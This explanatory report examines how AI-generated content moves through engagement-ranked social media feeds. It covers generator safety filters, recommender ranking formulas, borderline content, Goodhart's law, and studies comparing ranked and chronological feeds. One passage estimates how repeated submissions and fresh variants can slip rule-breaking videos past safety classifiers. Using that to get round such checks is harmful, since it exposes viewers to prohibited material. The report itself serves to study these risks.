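# Safety of AI-generated content in feeds that optimize for engagement

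## How does generated content enter a feed ranked by engagement?

A feed is the scrolling list of posts a user sees when opening an app such as Instagram, TikTok, Facebook or X. Software called a recommender chooses and orders the posts for each user. Most large feeds rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares and other reactions the platform expects from that user. The platform then records how the user actually reacts. Until a few years ago, people made nearly everything in these feeds. A growing part now comes from generative AI, which produces pictures, videos or voices from a short written request. The companies that run the generators check the results for nudity, gore, hate and other prohibited content.

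Generators and recommenders were developed separately, and researchers have mostly studied their risks separately. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025) at the image-sharing platform Pinterest argue that combining the two can cause unintended harm. They call these risks under-explored and focus mainly on stereotyping and poor service to some groups of users. The concern here is instead that a video can pass every safety check and still be very close to what the checks forbid. If people watch such videos for longer, a ranking by engagement may favour them, and the people or models that make videos may learn to make more of them.

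### One video, from prompt to feed

Suppose a creator asks a video generator for a twenty-second cartoon in which a strawberry locks its elderly mother out in the snow and films her begging to come in. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) lists similar animated dramas about cruel fruit among the current plagues of social media.

The first check comes before the generator runs. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a typical arrangement for a video model that came with its own social app. Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort items into categories, examined the prompt and stopped the job if it appeared to break policy. After the video was made, further models scanned its frames, its audio transcript and a written description of the scene, and could still block it. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according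 to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for still images. A safety filter is any check that blocks a prompt, an output or an upload because it appears to break the rules. The strawberry cartoon passes because it contains no gore, no sex and no real person.

The creator then posts the file to another company's app, which has its own filter. At TikTok, automated software reviews each upload using signals such as keywords, images, titles and audio. The video goes live if the software finds no violation, but if it detects a possible one, it either removes the video or sends it to safety staff. The prompt might have helped a reviewer understand the creator's purpose, but it stays with the company that ran the generator.

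No platform can score every video for every user, so the recommender narrows the field in steps. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, the process begins with public posts that follow Instagram's quality and integrity rules. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks about 1,000 videos, after which the system scores the top 200 for relevance and sorts them by score. X (2026), which has published code for its "For You" feed, draws candidates from accounts the user follows and from a search across all posts. In that search, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The system then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's, which allows a creator with no followers to reach strangers.

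Ranking follows. X gives the rule as a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X's model predicts how likely a user is to take various actions on a post, including liking, replying, reposting, sharing and lingering, and each action has a weight in the post's score. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. X's description doesn't give the values, so this example uses invented ones: 1 for a like, 3 for a share and −20 for a report. If the model gives a strawberry cartoon a 5% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a share and a 0.1% chance of a report, its score is 0.05 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.09. A baking video with a 6% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a share and no expected reports scores 0.075. The cartoon ranks higher, although fewer people would like it and some would report it. Facebook's video ranking uses similar predictions, including whether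 the user will watch for more than 30 seconds and whether they will click "Show less".

X filters out spam, violence and gore after it has scored and selected posts. The filters it runs before scoring remove duplicates, old posts, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain muted words. Facebook also applies its integrity checks to video results at the end of the process. These checks either remove a post or leave it in the position set by its predicted engagement, unless the platform has a separate rule for demoting it.

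Suppose a user watches a cruel AI-generated cartoon for nineteen seconds, winces, and sends it to a friend. The platform logs the watch time and the share, but not the wince. It can use this log to make later predictions about the same video. Facebook's inputs, for example, include how often people have shared a video, how many "Haha" reactions it has drawn and how long people watch it on average. The log also serves as training data. Developers compare what the model predicted with what users did, and adjust the model to reduce the error. X has removed its hand-written signals of relevance and has its model learn from engagement histories instead. If cruel cartoons hold people's attention, the model can learn this from the log without anyone at X deciding that cruelty should do well. A feedback loop is a cycle in which users' reactions change what the system ranks highly or generates next.

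This account rests on the companies' own descriptions. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that X has released only part of its code, and the media research institute doubts that the release will bring clarity. The order of the steps is fairly certain, but it is much less certain how much influence each step has.

### Content near the line

Borderline content is close to what the rules forbid, but either the rules allow it or the filter passes it. An example is a generated photograph of a woman in a see-through dress. Instagram removes nudity, but under its recommendation guidelines as of April 2024, users could post pictures of people in see-through clothing, and the platform could decline to recommend them.

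A health clip is harder to classify. A synthetic doctor might tell viewers that many people sleep better after a week of cherry juice, over footage of a hand dropping pill bottles into a bin. Every spoken sentence may be true, but the clip still misleads. Instagram put exaggerated health claims, such as "miracle cures", in the same class of content that it allowed but might not recommend. The nearest entry on Instagram's list for the strawberry and its mother was people fighting, which hardly describes a staged humiliation in which no living thing suffers. The cartoon would also fall outside the limits that Meta announced in December 2026 for unlabelled AI content, because Harrison Dupré reports that they apply to realistic material and not to obviously unreal clips.

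A yes-or-no filter must let some borderline generated content through, first because the platform's rules permit it. Clothing in an image can be more or less sheer, and exaggeration turns into falsehood gradually. Wherever a platform draws the line, some content will fall just inside it, and a perfect filter would correctly let that content through. Moving the line only changes which content falls just inside it.

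The other reason is that filters make mistakes. A classifier typically produces a score, and its operator picks the cut-off above which the filter blocks an item. A stricter cut-off blocks more bad items but also more harmless ones. OpenAI measured both kinds of mistake for Sora 2, using thousands of prompts written to provoke violations and a version of the model built to comply with them. For violence and gore, the filter missed 4.9% of the unsafe videos and blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. For self-harm, it missed 0.3% of the unsafe videos and blocked 5.4% of the harmless ones. In the 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, 1.09% of hostile prompts to the main model still resulted in the user seeing a rule-breaking picture.

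These stress tests do not measure how often violations occur in ordinary use, and they count only items that break the rules. In the Images 2.5 test, 77.0% of the hostile prompts produced a picture that OpenAI scored as safe. OpenAI does not report how many of those pictures only narrowly complied with the rules, which is the more interesting number for a feed ranked by engagement.

Platforms can limit who sees a post without removing it. Meta's *Taking action* describes a policy of showing some posts to fewer people even when they do not quite qualify for removal. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* says the size of the reduction can vary with the degree of confidence and the poster's past violations. Meta's *Helping Teens See Age-Appropriate Content*, updated in May 2026, describes separate tiers for content the company removes, avoids recommending, or hides from users under 18.

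Meta has loosened some of its other demotion rules. The change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines* shows that in October 2023 the company dropped its guideline on demoting borderline content because it now takes "a personalized ranking approach" to such posts. The demotion used to apply to everyone, but the treatment of these posts now depends on the user. If the personal adjustment relies on past engagement, it may be weakest for the people who react most to borderline posts, though Meta does not explain the method in the log. In July 2025 Meta also dropped its guideline on sensationalist health posts.

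### Four degrees of coupling

How much engagement can shape generated content depends on how closely the generator is connected to the feed. The connection is loosest when creators use whatever generator they like and upload the results to a feed that someone else runs. In October 2025, NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025) described videos from OpenAI's app flooding TikTok and Instagram Reels. Viewers' reactions retrain the recommender, as they do for any post, and reach the creator as view counts, but they don't change the generator. It is up to the creator to adapt, for example by basing the next prompt on a clip that drew ten times the audience of the one before it.

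A platform can also offer its own generator beside its feed, as OpenAI did with the Sora app and Meta did with Vibes. One company then holds the prompts, the videos and the reactions to them, and can use all three to decide which templates or examples to show the next creator. This shortens the time between seeing what works and making another video like it. Owning both the generator and the feed can also help safety, because the company knows how each video was made. OpenAI, for example, applied stricter thresholds to videos in Sora's social feed.

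Engagement shapes generated content more directly when developers train the generator on engagement data. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the general technique, though it covers users' preferences broadly rather than feeds in particular. In a version built for engagement, developers would first train a reward model on the logs to predict a score such as click rate. The generator would then produce candidates, the reward model would score them, and training would shift the generator's parameters towards whatever scored well. More simply, developers can skip the reward model and train the generator on pairs of items of which users preferred one. Either way, users' reactions change the generator itself, so it can come to produce cruel content because that draws engagement, even if no person has noticed the connection.

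Finally, a system can generate items to fit the interests it has inferred for a particular user. PMG, an image system in the survey by Xu and colleagues, turns pictures a user has previously interacted with into written descriptions. A language model then extracts the user's tastes from these descriptions to guide the next picture. This creates a private loop in which one person's reactions change what the system makes for that person. The loop does not require training on engagement, because some personalisation methods leave the model's parameters unchanged, but an operator could combine the two. Personalisation may also weaken user reporting as a safeguard, because a video made for one person has no earlier viewers who might have reported it.

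### The chain of links

The hypothesis that engagement ranking undermines the safety of generated content breaks into five claims, each open to a test of its own:

1. Borderline items pass the filter.
2. They draw more engagement per view than other items do.
3. Ranking by engagement gives them a larger share of all views than a stated alternative would, such as showing the newest posts first.
4. Creators or models respond by producing more of them.
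5. Users come to harm as a result.

The first claim is close to certain because the rules permit much of this material, though how much of it there is remains an open question. The second claim, that borderline items hold attention, could easily be false for some kinds of content. People may scroll past an image of a see-through dress or report it, and ranking formulas include negative weights for such reactions. Even where borderline items do hold attention, the third claim can be false, because a platform can demote them enough to cancel the advantage.

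The fourth claim separates this hypothesis from older complaints about recommenders. The first three would also fit a feed that over-serves borderline posts made entirely by people. Generation changes the supply of posts. A creator can generate twenty variants of the strawberry cartoon in less time than an animator needs to draw one, keep the variant that does best, and make new variants from it. A generator trained on engagement could do the same without a creator.

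View counts don't measure harm, so harm needs separate evidence. Most people who watch the clip of the strawberry's mother in the snow probably won't be harmed, but the cherry-juice clip could seriously harm the few viewers who stop taking their medicine because of it.

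## Why could ranking raise the share of borderline content after filtering?

Recommenders usually rank items without factoring in how narrowly they passed the filter, so borderline content can be rare among the items that pass but common among the items people see.

### The arithmetic of repeated ranking

Suppose 1,000 videos have passed the filter and 10 of them are borderline. The platform shows each video to 100 people. An ordinary video gets 5 reactions from its 100 views, and a borderline one gets 10. The platform then distributes the next batch of views in proportion to reactions. The borderline videos received 100 of the 5,050 reactions, so they get about 2.0% of the new views although they are only 1% of the videos.

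In general, let p be the supply share of borderline items and r the engagement ratio, meaning their engagement per view divided by that of other items. Each time the platform repeats the step, the ratio of borderline views to other views grows by a factor of r. After k rounds, the exposure share of borderline items is

p·r^k / (p·r^k + 1 − p)

The table gives the result for a supply share of 1%.

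| Engagement ratio r | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 24% | 91% |

When r is 1, the share stays the same because people react to borderline items as much as to other items. When r is below 1, ranking by engagement pushes borderline items out of view.

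The number of rounds matters as much as r, but borderline content's share of views compounds only if something carries the result of one round into the next. If a ranker scored items by engagement per view, that share would stop growing after the first round. Borderline videos would still draw twice as many reactions per view, so they would keep getting 2% of the views. Running totals can carry the result forward, because a video with more views is shared more times, and a ranker that uses that count may then give it still more views. Creators can also carry it forward by imitating whatever got the views, so that borderline content's share of views one month becomes its share of new videos the next. Imitation matters more for generated content because it is fast with a generator.

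The same rule appears in research on image generators that developers retrain on the pictures users pick. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that when users choose from a very large set of pictures, each round multiplies a picture's share by its appeal relative to the average. The effect is weaker when users choose from fewer pictures. If a picture is twice as appealing as the others (r = 2) and starts with a 1% share, a round in which users pick one of two candidates raises its share to about 1.3%, and a round in which they pick one of four raises it to about 1.6%.

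Fresh material also slows the process. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which each round mixes what users picked with a fixed stock of outside data. With enough outside data, the loop settles at the same outcome wherever it starts. A feed does something similar when it reserves some views for items regardless of their past engagement. In the large-menu version of their rule, with tastes held fixed, p = 1% and r = 2, the borderline share barely rises, to 1.3%, if the feed allots 20% of each round's views by engagement and spreads the rest evenly over the supply. The share settles at about 7% if the feed allots half by engagement, and at about 61% if it allots 80%. A platform could therefore rank partly by engagement with little effect on the borderline share, then see that share rise sharply after a moderate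 increase in the portion of views allotted by engagement.

### The best of n candidates

Handing out views in proportion to engagement is a gentle form of ranking. Sorting is harsher, because the top item takes the slot however narrow its lead. Suppose the recommender draws n candidates at random for one slot, and a borderline item always wins if there is one among them. The chance that none of the candidates is borderline is (1 − p)^n, so a borderline item takes the slot with probability

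1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, this is about 10% for 10 candidates and 63% for 100 after a single round. These figures are upper bounds because they are the result if a borderline item always ranks first when one is among the candidates.

Real rankers fall well short of it. A borderline video will often lose to a friend's wedding photos, and predictions of engagement are noisy. Suppose that scores for borderline and ordinary items follow bell curves of the same width, and that the average borderline item scores one standard deviation above the average ordinary one. Even with that large advantage, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would be borderline only about 8% of the time. Retrieval also selects candidates based on each user's history rather than at random, so some users will have no borderline candidates and others will have many.

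Feeds also fill many slots at once. *Spiral of Silence* (2025), a model of moderation and content creation, notes that Facebook's ranking trims thousands of candidate posts to a few hundred. If 30 of 3,000 candidates are borderline and ranking keeps 300 posts, at most 10% of those kept can be borderline. But for someone who reads only the first 30 posts, all 30 could in principle be borderline.

### Goodhart's law

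Platforms rank by engagement partly because it is a rough sign of what people value, since people tend to watch good videos for longer than dull ones. Goodhart's law is the observation that such signs become less reliable once someone optimises for them.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. In a feed, the measure would be predicted engagement, and the goal might be how glad people are, on reflection, to have seen a post. The two can agree well across all posts and still disagree at the top of the ranking, where a high score increasingly reflects a large error. For example, a cruel cartoon's long watch time contains an error if viewers winced at it, because the platform recorded how long they watched but not their discomfort.

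How much damage this does depends on how common very large errors are. If the goal and the errors both follow bell curves, the correlation between measure and goal among the top items falls towards zero, but very slowly. If the goal has a limited range and the errors follow a power law, under which enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the correlation at the top can turn negative. Pushing the measure higher then makes the outcome worse, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong form of the law. In the weak form, further optimisation is merely useless. Under their rule of thumb for errors with thick tails, a correlation of 0.9 across all items would not justify selecting much less than the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, and feeds usually select a far smaller share than 1%.

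It is unclear which case describes a feed. Share counts can vary enormously, so large errors are plausible there. A score built from predicted probabilities, like the one X uses, has a maximum, which limits the error and means it cannot follow a power law. Most of the theorems also assume that the error is independent of the goal. This is doubtful for borderline content, since engagement may overstate the value of cruel or misleading posts more than that of ordinary ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, selection can favour the worst items. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment that does not assume independence.

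El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender whose suggestions gradually changed what its user asked for. They scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm with a measure that underestimated how habit-forming the content was. Although the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, the version that ranked first on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as an illustration that such failures are possible, not as evidence about real platforms.

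Goodhart's law can also apply when people learn to exploit the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in building AI systems, lists this adversarial mechanism as one of four behind the law. In a feed, creators have the most obvious reason to exploit engagement, and generative AI makes it easier.

### What cheap generation adds

Cheap generation increases the supply of items, but it doesn't necessarily raise n for each slot, because retrieval picks a limited number of candidates. A larger pool mostly lets retrieval find closer matches to the user's past behaviour. Posting more may also bring a creator more views directly. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models creators who choose how often to post, with each user's attention divided according to both merit and posting frequency, so a creator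 can gain views without making better videos.

Extra volume raises the borderline share only if borderline output grows faster than other output. If everyone triples their output, p stays at 1%, but if only the makers of borderline videos do, p rises to 2.9%, and one round of ranking with r = 2 takes the exposure share to 5.7%. Copying can cause this uneven growth. If a cartoon about a cruel strawberry does well on Monday, other creators could post versions with cruel pears and cruel lemons by Tuesday, while someone who films a real bakery would still need access to one.

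Creators can also select among versions of a picture before they upload one. Suppose each version has a score from 0 (entirely innocuous) to 1 (just inside the filter's cut-off). Suppose also that engagement rises with the score and that the versions that pass the filter are spread evenly over the range. A single version then scores 0.5 on average, while the most engaging of n versions scores n / (n + 1) on average, or about 0.95 for 20 versions. A creator who picks the best-performing version from each batch can therefore end up close to the cut-off without knowing where it is or intending to approach it.

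People can also get rule-breaking videos past a filter by trying repeatedly. At the 4.9% miss rate for violence and gore in OpenAI's Sora 2 test, someone who submitted 20 rule-breaking videos would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the filter's mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because variants of one video look alike. The true chance could be much lower for a video the filter usually catches and much higher for one it usually misses.

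*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) examines how the mix of content on a platform changes when every creator can use a generator. In its model, no creator strictly prefers to work by hand once the market settles. Generated content also distorts the mix unless the generator reproduces the undistorted mix perfectly, and none of the payment schemes studied in the paper removes the distortion. This result supports the idea that generators change what creators supply, but it does not imply that the supply becomes more harmful.

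### Creators who compete for engagement

Whether creators shift toward harmful content depends on what they gain by it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) describes each item by two numbers, its quality and its use of gaming tricks such as clickbait or offensive language. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Quality makes users better off, while tricks make them worse off. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would accept, and that item's creator earns a fixed reward. Borderline content fits this model if coming close to the line works as a trick.

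In one version of the model,

engagement = quality + tricks

benefit to the user = quality − tricks / t + α

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of an item on which the creator spent no effort. If t and α are both 1 and tricks take no effort, a creator who invests nothing in quality can add 1 unit of tricks before the user refuses the item. A creator who invests 2 units in quality can add 3 units of tricks, for a total engagement of 5. Users accept more tricks in a higher-quality item, so quality and tricks tend to rise together. If the same holds for cartoons, the best-animated ones may also be among the cruellest.

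In both examples the user's benefit is zero. If recommendations were random, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or tricks, and the user's benefit would be α, which is 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendation whenever α is positive and all users have the same tolerance. When tolerance varies, either system can be better for users.

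In the model, when all users are alike, the average quality of what people consume falls as tricks become more expensive, because creators must still use tricks to compete and have less left to spend on quality. By this logic, a generator that makes sensational variants cheaper could improve the quality of what people watch. Users would gain little, since competing creators would add more tricks and offset most of the improvement. Generators also make quality cheaper to produce, as with good animation, and the net effect depends on which cost falls further.

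Immorlica and colleagues checked whether quality and tricks rise together, using a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the author seemed and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is poor evidence about quality, because likes are a form of engagement and the same result would appear if anger attracted likes.

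Few creators will have worked out an equilibrium, but some act on beliefs about the ranking. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) describes earlier research in which creators who thought algorithms favoured provocative content changed what they made. This is relevant to the claim that supply responds to engagement, and creators can respond this way even if their belief is wrong.

### Tastes that change

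The formula treats r as a constant, but people may come to like what they watch. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility with a recommender that never shows harmful items. Those items exist only off the platform, where users can find them on their own.

At each step, the user either picks a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and picks from everything available, including harmful items. A list of numbers represents the user's tastes, and another represents each item. The better the two match, the more likely the user is to choose the item. The recommender tries to maximise

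probability of a click − λ × probability of a harmful choice

where λ sets how heavily harm counts against clicks.

If tastes never change, the recommendations that get the most clicks also minimise harm for any value of λ, because each time a user clicks on a safe recommendation, they don't go looking elsewhere. Under these assumptions, a platform that added a harm penalty to its objective but treated tastes as fixed would therefore make the same recommendations as before.

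Chee and colleagues then let the user's tastes move slightly towards each item the user consumes, while a pull towards the original tastes limits the drift. A safe item that resembles harmful ones, as a video that stops just short of gore might, can then get a click now and make a harmful choice more likely later. One method is to find the best recommendations for current tastes, calculate where tastes will settle, and repeat. Chee and colleagues prove that this method can fall short of the best policy by any amount, because each step treats tastes as fixed and so ignores λ. Their own method calculates how changing the recommendations would alter the tastes the user eventually settles on.

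They tested it on films, using ratings from the MovieLens database to set the users' starting tastes and the films' profiles. A film counted as harmful if the parental guide on the film site IMDb rated it "Severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. For each of five genres, they took 100 users and the 100 films with the most ratings, recommended one film at a time and set λ to 100. In science fiction, the policy that anticipated changing tastes led to a harmful choice 3.7% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the policy that treated tastes as fixed. It also had a higher click rate, 81% compared with 75%. Harmful choices were less common in the other four genres too. The gain over the repeated method was less consistent. In fantasy, both methods led to harmful choices 3.4% of the time, and the repeated method drew slightly more clicks.

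Only the starting points of this experiment came from real people. The researchers computed everything afterwards from their assumed rule for how tastes change, so the results cannot show that watching one violent film makes people want another. A "Severe" rating for profanity is also a weak measure of harm. None of the rival policies maximised long-run clicks alone, so the experiment does not show how many clicks a platform would have to give up to get the reduction in harm.

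If exposure shifts tastes towards borderline content, r will grow as the feed runs. If r starts at 2 and rises by 10% each round, the exposure share in the worked example reaches 46% after five rounds, instead of the 24% it reaches when r stays at 2. Wei and colleagues, who let users' tastes and a generator's output change together, describe an extreme version called "winner lock-in", in which one kind of item eventually takes over completely. Their guarantee covers only an item that already makes up more than half of the output and already suits users' tastes closely, so it does not apply to borderline content that starts at 1%.

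### Where the argument breaks down

The argument fails if engagement is unrelated to how close a post is to the line. For toxic posts, there is some evidence that the two are related. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues found in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* that hiding such posts reduced the time people spent on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Toxic posts are only one kind of borderline content, and r may well be below 1 for others.

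In a personalised feed, the overall share of borderline content can rise even when the average r is below 1. Suppose that a tenth of users engage with borderline items four times as much as with other items, while the rest engage half as much. The average r is then 0.85. If the feed ranks separately for each user, the borderline share rises from 1% to 91% after five rounds in the first group and falls almost to zero for everyone else. Across all users, it rises to about 9%, and the first group sees nearly all of that content.

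Ranking penalties can cancel the advantage of borderline items. With r = 2, halving the score of every borderline item brings the effective ratio back to 1. But the penalty only affects items that the platform recognises as borderline. If the platform recognises 60% of them, the other 40% keep their advantage, and the total borderline share still reaches 12% after five rounds. A generator could keep the recognition rate low by producing new variants.

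Platforms do use such penalties, and sometimes have commercial reasons to. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from a workshop of academics and people who build ranking systems. In one experiment, Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. A platform that judges changes by a two-week test could therefore reject a penalty that would increase engagement within a year.

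Penalties may also explain why removing the ranking does not always help. Cunningham and colleagues report that when researchers gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of untrustworthy content those users saw rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual ranking used measures of both quality and engagement, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of engagement.

Users who dislike what they see may leave. How much this restrains a platform depends on whether users consider the harm when choosing where to spend their time. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025) models platforms that choose how much harmful but engaging content to show. A platform without competitors shows little of it if most users consider the harm, since showing more would drive them away, and a lot of it if few do. Competition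 does not necessarily reduce harmful content. When most users overlook the harm, the dominant platform shows as much harmful content as it can, and the more careful users go to its rival. The paper cites evidence that up to 60% of social media users have self-control problems of this sort.

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) also finds that a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful content that keeps people online for longer. In the model, this incentive disappears if users pay a subscription, because harmful content lowers what they are willing to pay. That result assumes that the platform's value to each user does not depend on how many others have joined, which is a poor description of most social networks.

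Advertisers who don't want their brands to appear beside offensive posts can push platforms to show less borderline content. Griffin (2023), in *From brand safety to suitability*, notes that scholars have identified the need to attract advertisers as a key influence on moderation. Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, find that a platform is likely to moderate too little when users and advertisers feel the same way about unsafe content, and too much when their preferences conflict. Pressure from advertisers is probably stronger on content that looks bad beside an advertisement, such as staged cruelty, than on a polished health clip whose claims an advertiser would have to check.

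## Does content near the line draw more engagement, and does ranking amplify it?

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published a note on how the company decides what to remove (copy released by the Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020). He wrote that Facebook's research suggested people engage more with a post on average as it gets close to the line, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He said this happened wherever Facebook drew the line, and in almost every category of content. His examples were photos with revealing clothing or suggestive poses, and posts that were offensive but did not meet Facebook's definition of hate speech. He used the claim to justify showing such posts to fewer people.

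If Zuckerberg was right, the engagement ratio r is above 1 for most borderline content. But the text of the note doesn't include the number of posts, the size of the increase, or an explanation of how Facebook measured a post's distance from the line. It refers to a graph, but that graph was meant to show how Facebook wanted distribution to fall as posts became more sensational. Zuckerberg was a little more cautious when he repeated the claim to reporters the same day, saying that people "seem to engage with it more", according to Bloomberg's *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018).

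Engagement might rise near the line, wherever the line is, because more sensational posts draw more engagement. A stricter rule would then remove the most engaging posts and leave the next most engaging ones at the new edge. Another possible explanation is that people are drawn to things that seem barely permitted. The pattern could also be partly an artefact of how platforms find borderline posts. If reviewers mostly examine posts that many people have seen or reported, the borderline posts they know about will be unusually popular.

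A proper test would need a random sample of posts, view counts for each, and raters who judged how close each post came to the line without knowing how popular it was. No independent researchers appear to have published one.

### Engagement with questionable posts

Posts that a platform has judged questionable but left up are a rough proxy for content near the line. *I Won the Election!* (2021) compares tweets that carried Twitter's warning labels with unlabelled tweets from the same users. Only 26% of the users got more likes on their unlabelled tweets, and only 35% got more replies on them. This fits Zuckerberg's claim, but the paper's explanation is that Twitter probably prioritized popular tweets for labelling. The comparison also uses total reactions rather than reactions per view, so a labelled tweet could get more reactions just because more people saw it.

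Experiments avoid this problem. The strongest evidence comes from the study mentioned earlier, in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were hidden. According to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), toxic here means rude, disrespectful or hostile, and the study had 742 users. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts from a randomly chosen group of these users, who also saw fewer advertisements. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found evidence that toxicity makes people curious, which would explain how people can engage with posts they dislike.

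The evidence on political hostility is less consistent. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) reports that people are much more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that mentioning opponents predicts sharing better than emotional language does. A 2021 meta-analysis by Brady and Van Bavel, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that tweets were 12% more likely to be shared for each additional moral-emotional word. These correlations may partly reflect who posts such content and who follows those accounts.

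*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. The researchers used a language model to identify the hostile posts, which expressed several antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or distrust of the other side. Hostile posts may therefore seem to draw more engagement partly because they are political, at least on X.

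Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, who build ranking systems, found that engagement and quality were more strongly opposed in political and health content than elsewhere. Leaked Facebook analyses also showed that highly engaging health content tended to be of low quality. Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, describes an analysis of millions of posts in which lower-quality news drew more engagement on seven platforms. Most low-quality news is within the rules, and only some of it is close to breaking them.

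The answer also depends on which reactions a platform counts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) scored posts in the feeds of 715 American X users for the values they expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the users' stated values. The posts that users liked and reposted tended to match their values. People often reply to object, and the posts users replied to matched their values much less well. For Democrats, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.07.

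Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that the researchers recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose one post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, while another has a 3% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. With weights of 1 and 27, the first scores 0.077 and the second 0.165, so the second ranks higher even if the replies are objections. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook addressed this problem in 2021 by removing the weight it gave to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

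### Ranked feeds compared with chronological ones

To find out whether a ranking favours a kind of content, researchers need to know what the same user would have seen without that ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the engagement-ranked and chronological timelines of 806 Twitter users in the United States, recruited in February 2023. The researchers mixed together the top ten tweets from each of a user's two timelines and asked the user to rate each tweet.

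The ranked tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the chronological ones. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Labels from the language model GPT-4 gave broadly the same results, so the finding does not rest only on users' perceptions.

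Overall, users said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of about twenty they had rated. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement timeline. However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing tweets that attacked the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what users say they want may therefore still show them content that offends other people.

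*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on X, with data from the summer of 2023. The experiment randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both feeds. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Posts by political activists were 27% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, while posts by news organisations were 58% less likely. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear there, and liberal posts about 3% more likely.

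These shifts are large enough to matter but much smaller than in the earlier worked example, where r was 2. Either r is closer to 1 for political posts, or something stops the gains from compounding.

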